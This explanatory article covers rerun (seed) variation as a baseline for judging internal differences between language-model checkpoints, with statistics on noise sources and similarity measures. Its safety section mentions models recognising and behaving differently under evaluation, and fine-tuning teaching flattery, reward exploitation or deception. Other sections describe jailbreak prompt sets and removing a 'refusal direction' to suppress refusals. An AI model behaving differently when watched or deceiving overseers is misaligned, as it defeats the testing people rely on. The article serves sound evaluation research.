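# Run-to-run variation as a baseline for judging differences between model checkpoints

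## What a rerun baseline is and why comparing two checkpoints needs one

A rerun baseline is a record of how much two AI models differ when both come from the same training procedure and only chance varies. It provides a reference for judging how much a model has changed from an earlier version of itself. In one recent case, a short round of extra training changed an internal graph of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model from Alibaba, by about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. Two repeats of that training, with only the random numbers changed, were already about 0.036 apart.

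An analyst with only one "before" model and one "after" model would have attributed the whole 0.06 to the training. The figures come from *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, October 2026), a preprint that is so far the most direct study of how large an internal change must be before it can be attributed to new training. The study covers small models and applies its full protocol to only one of them, and no independent replication is known.

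### Terms

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. A *checkpoint* is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further, usually for a much shorter time, on material chosen for a particular purpose. When an analyst compares two checkpoints, the earlier one is called the *predecessor*. A fine-tuned model's predecessor is normally the base model it started from.

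The *recipe* is everything about a training run that the developers fix: the data, the objective, the number of steps, and settings (hyperparameters) such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Some weights' starting values and the order of the training examples are random. Both come from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. A *rerun* is another training run with the same recipe and a new seed. Even training again with the same seed can produce a different model. Chen and colleagues repeated training at a fixed seed and did not get bit-for-bit identical weights.

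*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next. A *model diff* compares the internals of two checkpoints, most often their activations on the same texts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reason for studying the difference instead of the whole model. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the training before it, so its changes should be limited in scope and easier to understand than everything the model has learned.

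Raw activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. To make them readable, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a *feature*, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a kind of punctuation. For Qwen3, the dictionary had 32,768 features, with 50 active at a time, and the graph showed which features in one layer of the model were active together with which in a later layer.

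The *displacement* between two checkpoints is the measured internal distance between them. A *contrast* is the displacement between the predecessor and one run of the new recipe. The *rerun band* is the range of displacements between pairs of reruns. A contrast is *outside the band* if it is larger than every displacement in that range.

### The reference distribution

Someone who steps on a bathroom scale five times in a minute might read 70.1, 70.4, 69.9, 70.2 and 70.5 kg. These readings differ from one another by 0.1 to 0.6 kg, although the person's weight hasn't changed. If the scale shows 0.4 kg less after a week of dieting, that is no evidence that the diet worked, because repeated readings differ by that much anyway. A loss of 3 kg would be evidence, since it is much larger than those differences. Statisticians call the spread of results expected when nothing of interest has happened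 a *null distribution*, or reference distribution, and a 0.4 kg change can't be interpreted without one.

For two checkpoints, the rerun band serves the same purpose as those repeated weighings. The claim to be tested is that the new checkpoint differs from its predecessor no more than repeated runs of the same training differ from each other.

As a simplification, suppose each run of the recipe shifts the model by a common amount *s* and by a private amount *p* that depends on the seed. Suppose also that the private shifts are perpendicular to the common shift and to each other. By Pythagoras, the contrast, or distance from the base to a run, is √(*s*² + *p*²). The common shift cancels between two reruns, so the distance between them is √(2*p*²). The contrast therefore exceeds the rerun distance, and the test catches the common shift, exactly when *s* is larger than *p*.

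If *s* is nine tenths of *p*, the contrast is 1.35*p* and the rerun distance is 1.41*p*. The contrast is therefore inside the band, even though the recipe has a sizeable effect that every run shares. This is why Chen and colleagues treat a contrast inside the band as a *non-detection*, which leaves open whether anything changed. Their measure, the overlap between two sets of graph links, does not follow the Pythagorean theorem, so the geometric picture illustrates the logic but does not provide a correction factor.

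### Three kinds of noise

A comparison of two models has at least three sources of variation, and reducing one does not reduce the others.

*Sampling error* comes from testing on a finite set of questions. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, a different 1,000 would give the same model a somewhat different score. If the model generates its answers partly at random, a second attempt at the same questions can also change the score. More questions and more attempts reduce this error, and estimating it takes no extra training.

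*Instrument noise* comes from the measuring tool. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt their graphs on a different type of graphics processor, the result changed about as much as it would have if they had rerun the training. Feature dictionaries also add noise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features, though they differed only in their seed. A tool can also err in the same direction every time, which repeated measurement will not reveal. Minder and colleagues found such an error in the crosscoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Its standard training objective could make a concept look new in the fine-tuned model when the base model also had it.

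*Training variation* is a real difference between the checkpoints, so it would still appear with a perfect tool and an endless test. Measuring its size requires further training runs.

Whether training or evaluation contributes more to the variation between reruns depends on the measurement. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates the training seed, which gives a new set of weights, from the evaluation seed, which only gives new answers from the same weights. It reports a spread across training seeds roughly fifty times the spread across evaluation seeds. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which studies labels that sort training problems by difficulty, found that evaluation contributed more. Many labels differed between two training seeds, but evaluating one checkpoint twice reproduced about 81% of that disagreement in one setting and 74% in another (the second figure rests on a single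 pair of seeds). Determining how much of the spread between reruns comes from training therefore requires evaluating one checkpoint at least twice.

### A noise floor measured: fine-tuning for Greek

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos left this check until late. They fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek, but accuracy barely moved. They suspected their training data and built five more datasets, none of which improved accuracy. They then retrained one configuration of a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters under three seeds, keeping the data, settings and number of steps the same. They used the same 1,000 test questions each time, and the models always gave their most probable answer, so the testing added no deliberate randomness.

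| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The mean scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The sampling error for a test of this size is ±3.4 points, and the two researchers call training variation "roughly twice as large". They seem to be comparing the full 7.7-point range with half the width of the sampling interval. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 is about two and a half times as large.

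Neither ratio is very reliable, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The study's own 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the low end is above 1.7, so the ordering is more certain than the size of either ratio. The interval also depends on the variation being normally distributed, but two scores near 76 and one at 68.7 look more like the results of a recipe that occasionally fails. Kirouane and Petrocheilos raise this possibility and put the failure rate at roughly one run in three, but an estimate from three runs can only be a guess.

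Every difference in accuracy the researchers had measured between datasets and recipes was smaller than 7.7 points, so they had to drop five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one accuracy result, a 6.9-point difference between two ways of ordering the training, because it was based on 15 separately trained models instead of one pair. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% probability would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. They didn't have the resources to run either number.

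Some quantities were more stable. Under all three seeds, the models reasoned in Greek throughout, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The lengths are better evidence of stability, because the share of Greek was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. Noise depends on both the measurement and the training recipe, so a rerun band for accuracy does not show how much a feature graph will vary. Chen and colleagues therefore use the same estimator for the contrast and the rerun band.

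### Earlier work on seeds

This part is history. Researchers have studied the effect of the seed for more than a decade, mostly for reasons unconnected with model diffs.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four had nearly the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity was most strongly correlated with its own. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but other units had no good counterpart, with correlations as low as about 0.3, so the networks differed internally despite their similar accuracy.

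In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model at the time, 2,100 times on four tasks. They varied only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best run reached 77.3%, while earlier publications had reported about 70% for the same model. Data order and starting weights contributed about equally to the spread in results.

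*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) later found much the same in pretraining, with five models per condition. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone produced nearly as much spread in the loss (the model's prediction error) as varying both. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

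In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, changing the starting weights and data order each time. They distinguished claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. Accuracy on a test of pronoun resolution hardly varied between runs. But a correlation used to measure gender bias on the same test ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with only one model could have reported a value anywhere in that range.

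Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples both the seeds and the test examples to estimate how much a result could vary. In one comparison of two ways to reduce the bias, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance alone) was 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between seeds and 0.053 when they allowed only for the finite test set. Allowing for both gave 0.132, so an analyst who allowed only for seeds would have reported a significant difference that the full analysis doesn't support.

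van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the exercise to text-generating models: ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, again varying starting weights and data order. Training was largely stable. Average accuracy differed little within each size, apart from two runs of the largest model that suffered sudden jumps in loss. Individual answers were another matter. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with matching scores could still answer many questions differently.

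Li and colleagues compared units, while the other four projects mainly measured losses, scores, answers and what simple classifiers could read from the activations. None of the five used run-to-run variation as the threshold for judging an internal difference between a model and its predecessor. The Multi-Bootstrap comes closest because it tests an intervention against seed variation, but it does so on scores. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the model diff itself. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), from the same month, calls for a similar baseline for measures of how fine-tuning changes the weights, and acknowledges that its own two seeds bound the variation "only roughly".

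### Why a safety assessor compares a model with its predecessor

Suppose a developer has come to trust a model after long testing and observation in use, and a new version arrives. Repeating the whole assessment is slow, and behavioural tests can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. If the new version's internals closely resemble those of the trusted one, some of the old evidence might carry over, and the assessor can focus on where they differ. Minder and colleagues make the same case for examining fine-tuning in particular, since it can introduce problems such as flattery of the user, and long training by reward could teach a model to exploit the reward or to deceive.

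Developers already compare checkpoints. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published assessment of the model, includes a section on "Internals based diffing" in its account of what changed during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic concluded that the model's "internal recognition of evaluation scenarios grew more salient during training". When researchers suppressed the features involved, bad behaviour increased in some cases, though the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The conclusion that this recognition grew relies on a comparison with an earlier checkpoint, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on how much the same quantity would vary if the training were repeated.

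If the band of run-to-run variation is too narrow, an assessor can mistake noise for a real change. Investigators then study a feature that another seed would not have produced, and credit or blame a dataset that had nothing to do with it. After enough false alarms, people stop acting on the method's warnings. If the band is too wide, the assessor can dismiss a real change as noise. This mistake is more dangerous, because the assessor then trusts the new model on evidence that applies only to the old one.

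Calling a difference between checkpoints "noise" can also mislead, because users get one particular checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a trained model from its training procedure. If an unlucky seed gave a checkpoint a dangerous tendency, that checkpoint really has the tendency, even though a rerun might lack it. The rerun band helps to decide whether the training recipe is responsible, but it cannot show that the model the developer is about to release is safe.

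## Choosing which reruns make up the baseline

The width of a rerun band depends on how much of the training the analyst repeats and what they leave to chance each time. The band is too narrow if the reruns hold fixed something that differs by chance between the two models being compared, and too wide if the reruns differ in something the developers chose, such as the number of training steps.

### What varies between runs of one recipe

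Pretraining starts with almost every weight set at random, whereas fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, which leaves little or nothing to randomise at the start. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, is a partial exception because it freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, part of which starts out random. In the fine-tuned Qwen models that Chen and colleagues studied, the adapter made up 0.37% of the parameters.

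Most recipes also vary the data order. Some use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and learns to write more answers like those that scored well. It picks its words partly at random, so two runs soon learn from different answers.

The hardware also adds variation. A graphics processor adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. Because the processor rounds as it goes, the totals can differ in their last digits, and every later training step builds on them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model from the same weights, with the same seed and code. After a single step, 93 to 96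 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, by a few parts in a million.

A seed can control everything on this list except the hardware, but whether it does depends on the program. The examples below come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference training, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

| Source of variation | Does the seed control it? | Example |
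|---|---|---|
| Starting weights or adapter | Yes, if the program sets the seed before it creates them | The seed of Chen and colleagues' first fine-tuned model fixed only the data order; for the reruns they set it earlier |
| Data order | Yes, if the program uses the seed to shuffle | Their preference-training program kept one fixed order under every seed |
| Dropout | Yes, where the recipe uses it | Chen and colleagues used it in supervised fine-tuning but not in preference training; Chang and colleagues turned it off |
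| Sampling in reinforcement learning | Only while two runs stay numerically identical | One different word changes the rest of the answer |
| Order of hardware arithmetic | No, unless the developers force a fixed order | Chang and colleagues did not |

A phrase like "four seeds" is incomplete unless the analyst says what the seeds changed. In DataDecide, the public collection of models that Chang and colleagues started from, one seed sets both the starting weights and the data order. In the later training they added, the seed sets only the data order, because that training initializes no new weights.

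When a recipe generates its own training data, developers also need to decide whether reruns share one dataset or each generate a new one. Chen and colleagues built one set of preference pairs, using the base model's own mistakes as the worse answers, and used it for every rerun. That suits a recipe that treats the pairs as a fixed dataset, but if the developers would generate new pairs each time they trained, reruns on one stored set leave out the variation that comes from generating them.

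### How much of the training to repeat

The reruns should start from the last checkpoint that the two models have in common and repeat everything after it, since any of that could have turned out differently. Everything before that checkpoint is identical in both models and can't contribute to their difference.

If the comparison is between a fine-tuned model and its own base, the reruns start from that base and repeat only the fine-tuning. Randomness from pretraining should stay fixed because the claim is about what fine-tuning did to this particular base. If the comparison is instead with the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the reruns repeat only the stages after that checkpoint.

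Runs assumed to share a starting checkpoint may not, so the starting weights should be checked. Before their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce the published fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, using the base weights named in the model's documentation. Their model's refusals correlated with those of Ai2's model at only 0.81, although two of their own runs correlated with each other at 0.93. They compared the weights and found that Ai2 had started from a different branch of the pretraining. When they started from the right branch, the correlation with Ai2's model was 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.92 between their own two runs.

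When a developer replaces an old fine-tuning recipe with a new one and applies it to the same base, both recipes need reruns. In the simplified picture from the previous section, each run shifts the model by an amount common to its recipe and a private amount that depends on the seed. Suppose the two recipes have the same common shift, but the new one has private shifts twice as large, 2*p* instead of *p*. Two old runs are then about 1.41*p* apart, two new runs are about 2.83*p* apart, and an old run and a new run are √(*p*² + 4*p*²), or about 2.24*p*, apart. An analyst who repeated only the old recipe would wrongly conclude that the new one has a different common shift, when it is only less repeatable. An analyst who repeated only the new recipe could miss a real difference in the common shift, because the new runs vary so widely.

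A newly pretrained model and an older one share no checkpoint, so the reruns have to repeat both pretraining and fine-tuning, ideally for both models, for the reason just given. The compute this takes makes substitutes tempting. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for one pretraining rerun of a one-billion-parameter model and about 30 for the training after it.

Fine-tuning reruns are a poor baseline for comparing an old and a new model that come from different pretraining runs. The reruns all start from the same pretraining run, so its chance effects cancel when an analyst compares them with each other. The difference between the old and new models includes the full chance variation from pretraining.

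Intermediate cases follow the same rule. If developers continue pretraining from an earlier checkpoint, the reruns should branch off at that checkpoint. Even a short final stretch of pretraining can affect later behavior. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and others (2026) in which branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their text refused different requests after identical later training.

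### How alike two pretraining runs are

Chang and colleagues' main experiment measures how much run-to-run variation a fine-tuning baseline leaves out. It tests whether a model from a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, fails on the same jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

DataDecide contains models pretrained on 25 different collections of text, called data recipes. For each recipe, the researchers took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed. All 75 had trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then post-trained each base model twice with different seeds, which produced 150 models. The post-training procedure was the same for every model and consisted of supervised fine-tuning with safety examples, followed by preference training.

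Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another AI model, WildGuard, labelled every answer as a refusal or not. The share of non-refusals on each prompt gives each model a profile of 3,212 numbers. The researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean two models' non-refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two sets of ten and correlated the two half-profiles. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this correlation, *h*, into the reliability of the full profile, 2*h*/(1 + *h*). An *h* of 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945, close to what these models had. Dividing the correlation between two models by the square root of the product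 of their reliabilities estimates what it would be with unlimited answers. On the data recipe the researchers studied most closely, models with the same base had a raw correlation of 0.930, which the correction raises to 0.984 (0.930/0.945). Models from different pretraining runs had a raw correlation of 0.767, which rises to 0.811.

The correction removes only the noise from sampling answers, so differences between the trained models remain. It also passed a check in which the researchers post-trained twelve models a second time with the same base and seed. The corrected correlation between the two versions of each model averaged 0.9999.

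| What the two models share | All 25 data recipes | Main data recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and post-training seed | – | 0.9999 |
| Base model | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but not the run | – | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither base model nor pretraining data | 0.779 | – |

Subtracting these correlations from 1 gives displacements of 0.016 between models that share a base and 0.221 between models pretrained on different data. An assessor with only post-training reruns would find that a model pretrained on new data is almost fourteen times as far from the old model as the reruns are from each other, and would attribute the difference to the new data. But pretraining again on the old data produces a displacement of 0.189, about 86% of the total, so the new data adds only modestly to it. The three pairs of pretraining runs on the main data recipe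 correlated at 0.793 to 0.833, so a new model at the average of 0.779 would fall just outside that range.

The drop in correlation from a shared base model to separate pretraining runs appeared in all 25 data recipes, ranging from 0.145 to 0.209. On the main data recipe, it also appeared in models with 150 million parameters (0.204) and 300 million parameters (0.211), and it barely changed when the researchers replaced the safety examples with different ones. Even the lowest correlation, 0.779, overstates how alike the models are, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. When the researchers estimated this general difficulty and subtracted it, which they could do for a subset of 1,212 prompts, the drop on those prompts grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

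The main weakness of the measurement is that WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while a correction based on human labels gives 28%. If WildGuard repeated the same mistake on near-identical answers from models with the same base, it would make those models look too similar. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. The drop was 0.156 by their labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 by WildGuard's on the same answers. The human labels support the direction of the result but not its exact size. All the models are small and from one family, so the size of the drop in a frontier model is unknown.

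Which source of variation matters most depends on what the analyst measures. For a model's average non-refusal rate, as opposed to its pattern across prompts, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates have wide intervals. Even for this average, one model per data recipe was a poor guide. When Chang and colleagues ranked two recipes using one model each, the six-model averages gave the opposite order in 23.4% of cases.

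In older work on BERT, the pattern was reversed. According to Chang and colleagues, Zhong and others (2021) found that a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed did. So an analyst can't assume that the longest stage of training contributes the most variation to every measurement.

### Why the same seed does not give the same run

The comparisons across seeds don't show whether models with a common base agree because they share a seed or because they share a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the DataDecide models twice more with its original seed. The reruns had exactly the same starting weights as the original and, as far as the researchers could check, the same data order, but the hardware and some of the software were different.

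After post-training, models from these three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that share a base. Repeating the seed therefore closed about 18% of the gap between different-seed runs and models with a shared base. The change of hardware does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because the two new runs used the same type of processor and still correlated with each other at only 0.851. On harmless prompts, same-seed runs correlated less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851), so the small advantage from repeating the seed does not hold for every kind of prompt.

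The weights diverged early. After 100 steps, the distance between two same-seed runs was about 2% of the size of the weights. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the first of the new runs was 86% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would have been, and by the end it was 94% as far. The final distance was 1.34 times the size of the weights, compared with √2 (about 1.41) times for two uncorrelated sets of weights of equal size.

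Post-training, by contrast, varied much less when repeated from the same base with the same seed. The two sets of weights were 6.4 units apart, compared with 34.3 with a new seed. The two versions of each model also had practically the same pattern of refusals (correlation 0.9999). This is probably partly because post-training is short and makes small adjustments to an already trained model, so rounding differences have less opportunity to grow.

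A baseline for fine-tuning therefore needs reruns with new seeds. In this case, repeating one seed would give distances in the weights less than a fifth as large as they should be. In pretraining, same-seed reruns already contain most of the variation, but new seeds are still better because they add a little more.

To separate the two things that the pretraining seed controls, Chang and colleagues also trained one model with the starting weights of run 1 and the data order of run 2, and another with the reverse. Pairs that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. The results for the loss in *Pre-training under infinite compute* are consistent with these.

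These results don't rule out an effect from sharing one of them. The intervals around these figures (about 0.01 either way) account only for variation in the choice of prompts. When the researchers also accounted for variation in the choice of base models, the standard errors of the differences were 0.04 to 0.05, larger than the advantage of sharing the seed. Every pair that shared one factor also combined a run on the original hardware with a run on the new hardware, which could hide a small effect.

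### Whether the runs also differ inside

Behaviour can differ between two runs even if the mechanism behind it is the same. Chang and colleagues therefore examined refusal inside twelve models, which came from three pretraining runs on the main data recipe with four post-training seeds each. For each model, they averaged the activations over 256 harmful instructions and over 256 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction in activation space called the refusal direction. Removing it makes a model refuse much less often.

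From each model, the researchers removed a direction found in another model, then divided the effect by that of removing the model's own direction. A direction from the same base model with a different post-training seed worked about as well as the model's own (1.007 on average, 0.81 in the worst case). A direction from another pretraining run had almost no effect (0.003 on average). It was almost perpendicular to the model's own direction, so the runs appeared to have nothing in common in raw coordinates.

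Pretraining runs can arrange their internal coordinates differently, however, so the researchers also fitted a rotation to align one model's activations with the other's on a separate set of instructions. After rotation, the foreign direction achieved 0.90 of the effect on average and met a preset criterion in 11 of the 12 models. With a rotation fitted on mismatched instructions, it achieved 0.04.

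The runs therefore seem to have related mechanisms in different coordinates, but the evidence is incomplete. About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from formatting that every prompt shares. Without those activations, the rotated directions matched those of one base model's versions far less well. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. How well a direction matched also did not predict how well it worked. Chang and colleagues conclude only that a rotation can carry a working direction from one run to another, and leave open whether the second model uses that same direction.

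In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) also found that runs resemble each other at a coarse level. They trained a three-million-parameter model four times, with different starting weights and data order, and mapped how its components responded to different types of text. They describe the four maps as "remarkably similar", but they judged this by eye and had no rerun band.

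For separately pretrained models, a distance in raw coordinates is close to its maximum whether or not the recipe changed. The contrast and the rerun distances are both near that maximum, so comparing them gives little information about the recipe. Pretraining reruns are useful only with a measure that does not depend on each run's own coordinates. Fine-tuning reruns from one base largely avoid the problem because they start with the same coordinates.

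### Bands that are too narrow or too wide

Chen and colleagues built one band that did not include variation from data order, because their preference-training program showed the examples in the same order under every seed. The four reruns differed in their adapters' starting weights and in hardware effects. The distances between reruns ranged from 0.0303 to 0.0334, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. One of the four contrasts with the base model was outside this band, at 0.0356.

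They then trained four new models, shuffling the data separately for each. The distances between these reruns ranged from 0.0315 to 0.0357, with a standard deviation of 0.0019, and none of their four contrasts fell outside that range. Even the earlier contrast of 0.0356 would have fallen inside it, by 0.0001.

The narrower band could therefore have caused a false alarm. The missing shuffle may not explain the whole change, because each standard deviation comes from only four runs, and two sets of four could differ this much by chance.

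The reinforcement-learning band had the opposite fault. It combined six runs that had stopped at different points between 100 and 300 steps, and one of them used a modified reward. Only one of the 15 possible pairs matched in both recipe and number of steps. The distances within the other 14 pairs therefore reflected deliberate differences as well as chance.

Chen and colleagues later extended one run to compare three runs of the same recipe at 300 steps. The three distances between them gave a matched band of 0.0356 to 0.0384, while the mixed band was 0.0336 to 0.0394. One contrast, at 0.0390, was outside the matched band but inside the mixed one, so the choice of reruns alone would have changed the result. This illustrates the error but does not prove that the run had a real effect. Three distances will usually span a narrower range than fifteen, and they had computed the graphs on several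 types of processor, which can shift a value by more than the margin involved.

A positive finding is still safe when the band is too wide, since a contrast that exceeds that band would normally exceed the proper one too. But a band that is too wide can lead to missed changes, so Chen and colleagues report their reinforcement-learning result only as a non-detection.

### Borrowed baselines

If a recipe has no reruns, a band borrowed from another recipe may be misleading as a baseline. The band measures the chance variation of the other training, which can be very different from the variation that repeating this training would produce. A change may therefore be larger than one and smaller than the other.

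Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with a LoRA adapter and also by training all its weights, using the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Twenty LoRA reruns were 0.030 to 0.039 apart, while four full reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart. Judged against the LoRA reruns, any two full reruns would seem to differ by more than chance, because they were more than twice as far apart as any two LoRA reruns. Using the full reruns as the baseline for LoRA would hide a real effect, because the LoRA models were 0.057 to 0.064 from the base model. That is more than the distance between any two LoRA reruns but less than the distance between any two full reruns.

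Borrowing a band from another training recipe sometimes does no harm. The band for LoRA fine-tuning (0.034 to 0.038 with four runs) was almost the same as the band for reinforcement learning (0.035 to 0.039), and using either would have led to the same conclusion about the LoRA models. But the researchers knew this only because they had measured both. One could also argue that a borrowed band is safe if it comes from a noisier recipe, but establishing which recipe is noisier requires reruns of each.

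Researchers are most often tempted to borrow a baseline from a different training setup when they study public models. Tülu 3, an open series of models based on Llama 3.1 8B, has only one published checkpoint after preference training, so outsiders can't measure how much that stage varies between runs. Chen and colleagues had a band of run-to-run variation for preference training on their own small model, but declined to apply it to Tülu 3. Their training used an adapter and 398 preference pairs, while Tülu 3's changed all the weights and used about 271,000 pairs.

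### What to match and what to vary

| Item | In the reruns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Match the last checkpoint the two models share; start from scratch if there is none | Starting later leaves out variation that the contrast contains |
| Data, objective, reward and hyperparameters | Match | Deliberate differences widen the band |
| Number of training steps | Match | Same |
| Starting weights or adapter | Vary; set the seed before the program creates them | A fixed start can narrow the band |
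| Data order | Vary; confirm that the program really shuffles | Some programs ignore the seed |
| Dropout and sampling of answers | Vary, wherever the recipe uses them | They are part of the recipe's chance variation |
| Training data that a model generates | Generate it again, if the developers would do so for a new run | A stored set hides this source |
| Training hardware and software | Match where possible, and record both | Chang and colleagues detected no effect of a change, but could not exclude a small one |
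| Texts, feature dictionary, estimator and processor used for measuring | Match for every checkpoint, including the predecessor | Otherwise instrument noise enters the comparison |
| Choice of run | Apply the same rule to all | A released model picked as the best of several is not comparable with reruns that nobody selected |

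## Measuring the internal difference between two checkpoints

To judge whether two checkpoints differ by more than reruns do, an analyst needs a measure that reduces two models' activations to a single distance. Measures ignore different aspects of the activations, so two measures can rank the same pairs of models differently. Each measure also adds its own noise.

### When units do not correspond

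The simplest method is to run both models on the same texts and subtract their activations unit by unit. This works if each unit has the same function in both models, as it usually does in a base model and its fine-tuned version.

The units in two separate pretraining runs are not guaranteed to correspond. Swapping two units in one layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a unit-by-unit comparison shows a difference. Separate runs can differ in this way, and a quantity held in one unit in one run may also be spread across many units in the other. This is why Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation to their refusal directions.

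Such rearrangements don't affect several measures. In the formulas below, *A* is a table of one model's activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each text. *B* is the corresponding table for the other model. Analysts first centre both tables by subtracting averages, then scale them to the same overall size.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how the two models relate the texts to one another. Each model yields a table of similarities between every pair of texts, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. If both models treat the same texts as alike, it doesn't matter which units they use to do so. In its linear form, the distance is

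1 − ‖*AB*ᵀ‖² / (‖*AA*ᵀ‖ · ‖*BB*ᵀ‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A distance of 0 means that one set of activations is a rotated copy of the other. A distance of 1 means that no unit in one model is correlated with any unit in the other.

*Procrustes distance* is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations, *A*, to fit the other, *B*, as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖*B* − *RA*‖² over all rotations *R*, and lies between 0 and 2 when both sets are scaled so that ‖*A*‖ = ‖*B*‖ = 1.

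*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which activity is most strongly correlated. It repeats this for the remaining directions and averages the correlations. A common variant, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity.

These measures treat weak directions differently. Suppose a layer's activity varies in two unrelated directions, one three times as strong as the other, and a second model has lost the weaker one. The CKA distance is 0.006 out of 1, while the Procrustes distance is 0.10 out of 2. If the weaker direction had instead shrunk to a hundredth of its strength, unweighted CCA would give a distance of exactly 0, because a correlation doesn't depend on strength.

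### How well the measures track behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested all three measures on BERT and two of them on image-recognition networks. They reasoned that a good measure should stay small when only the seed changes and grow when a layer loses information that matters.

One test compared pairs of BERT models that differed in their pretraining seed. By projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than one model's seventh layer was from any of its own other layers. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than one model's seventh layer was to its own fourth or tenth. Procrustes distance gave larger values for different layers than for different seeds only when the layers were four or five steps apart.

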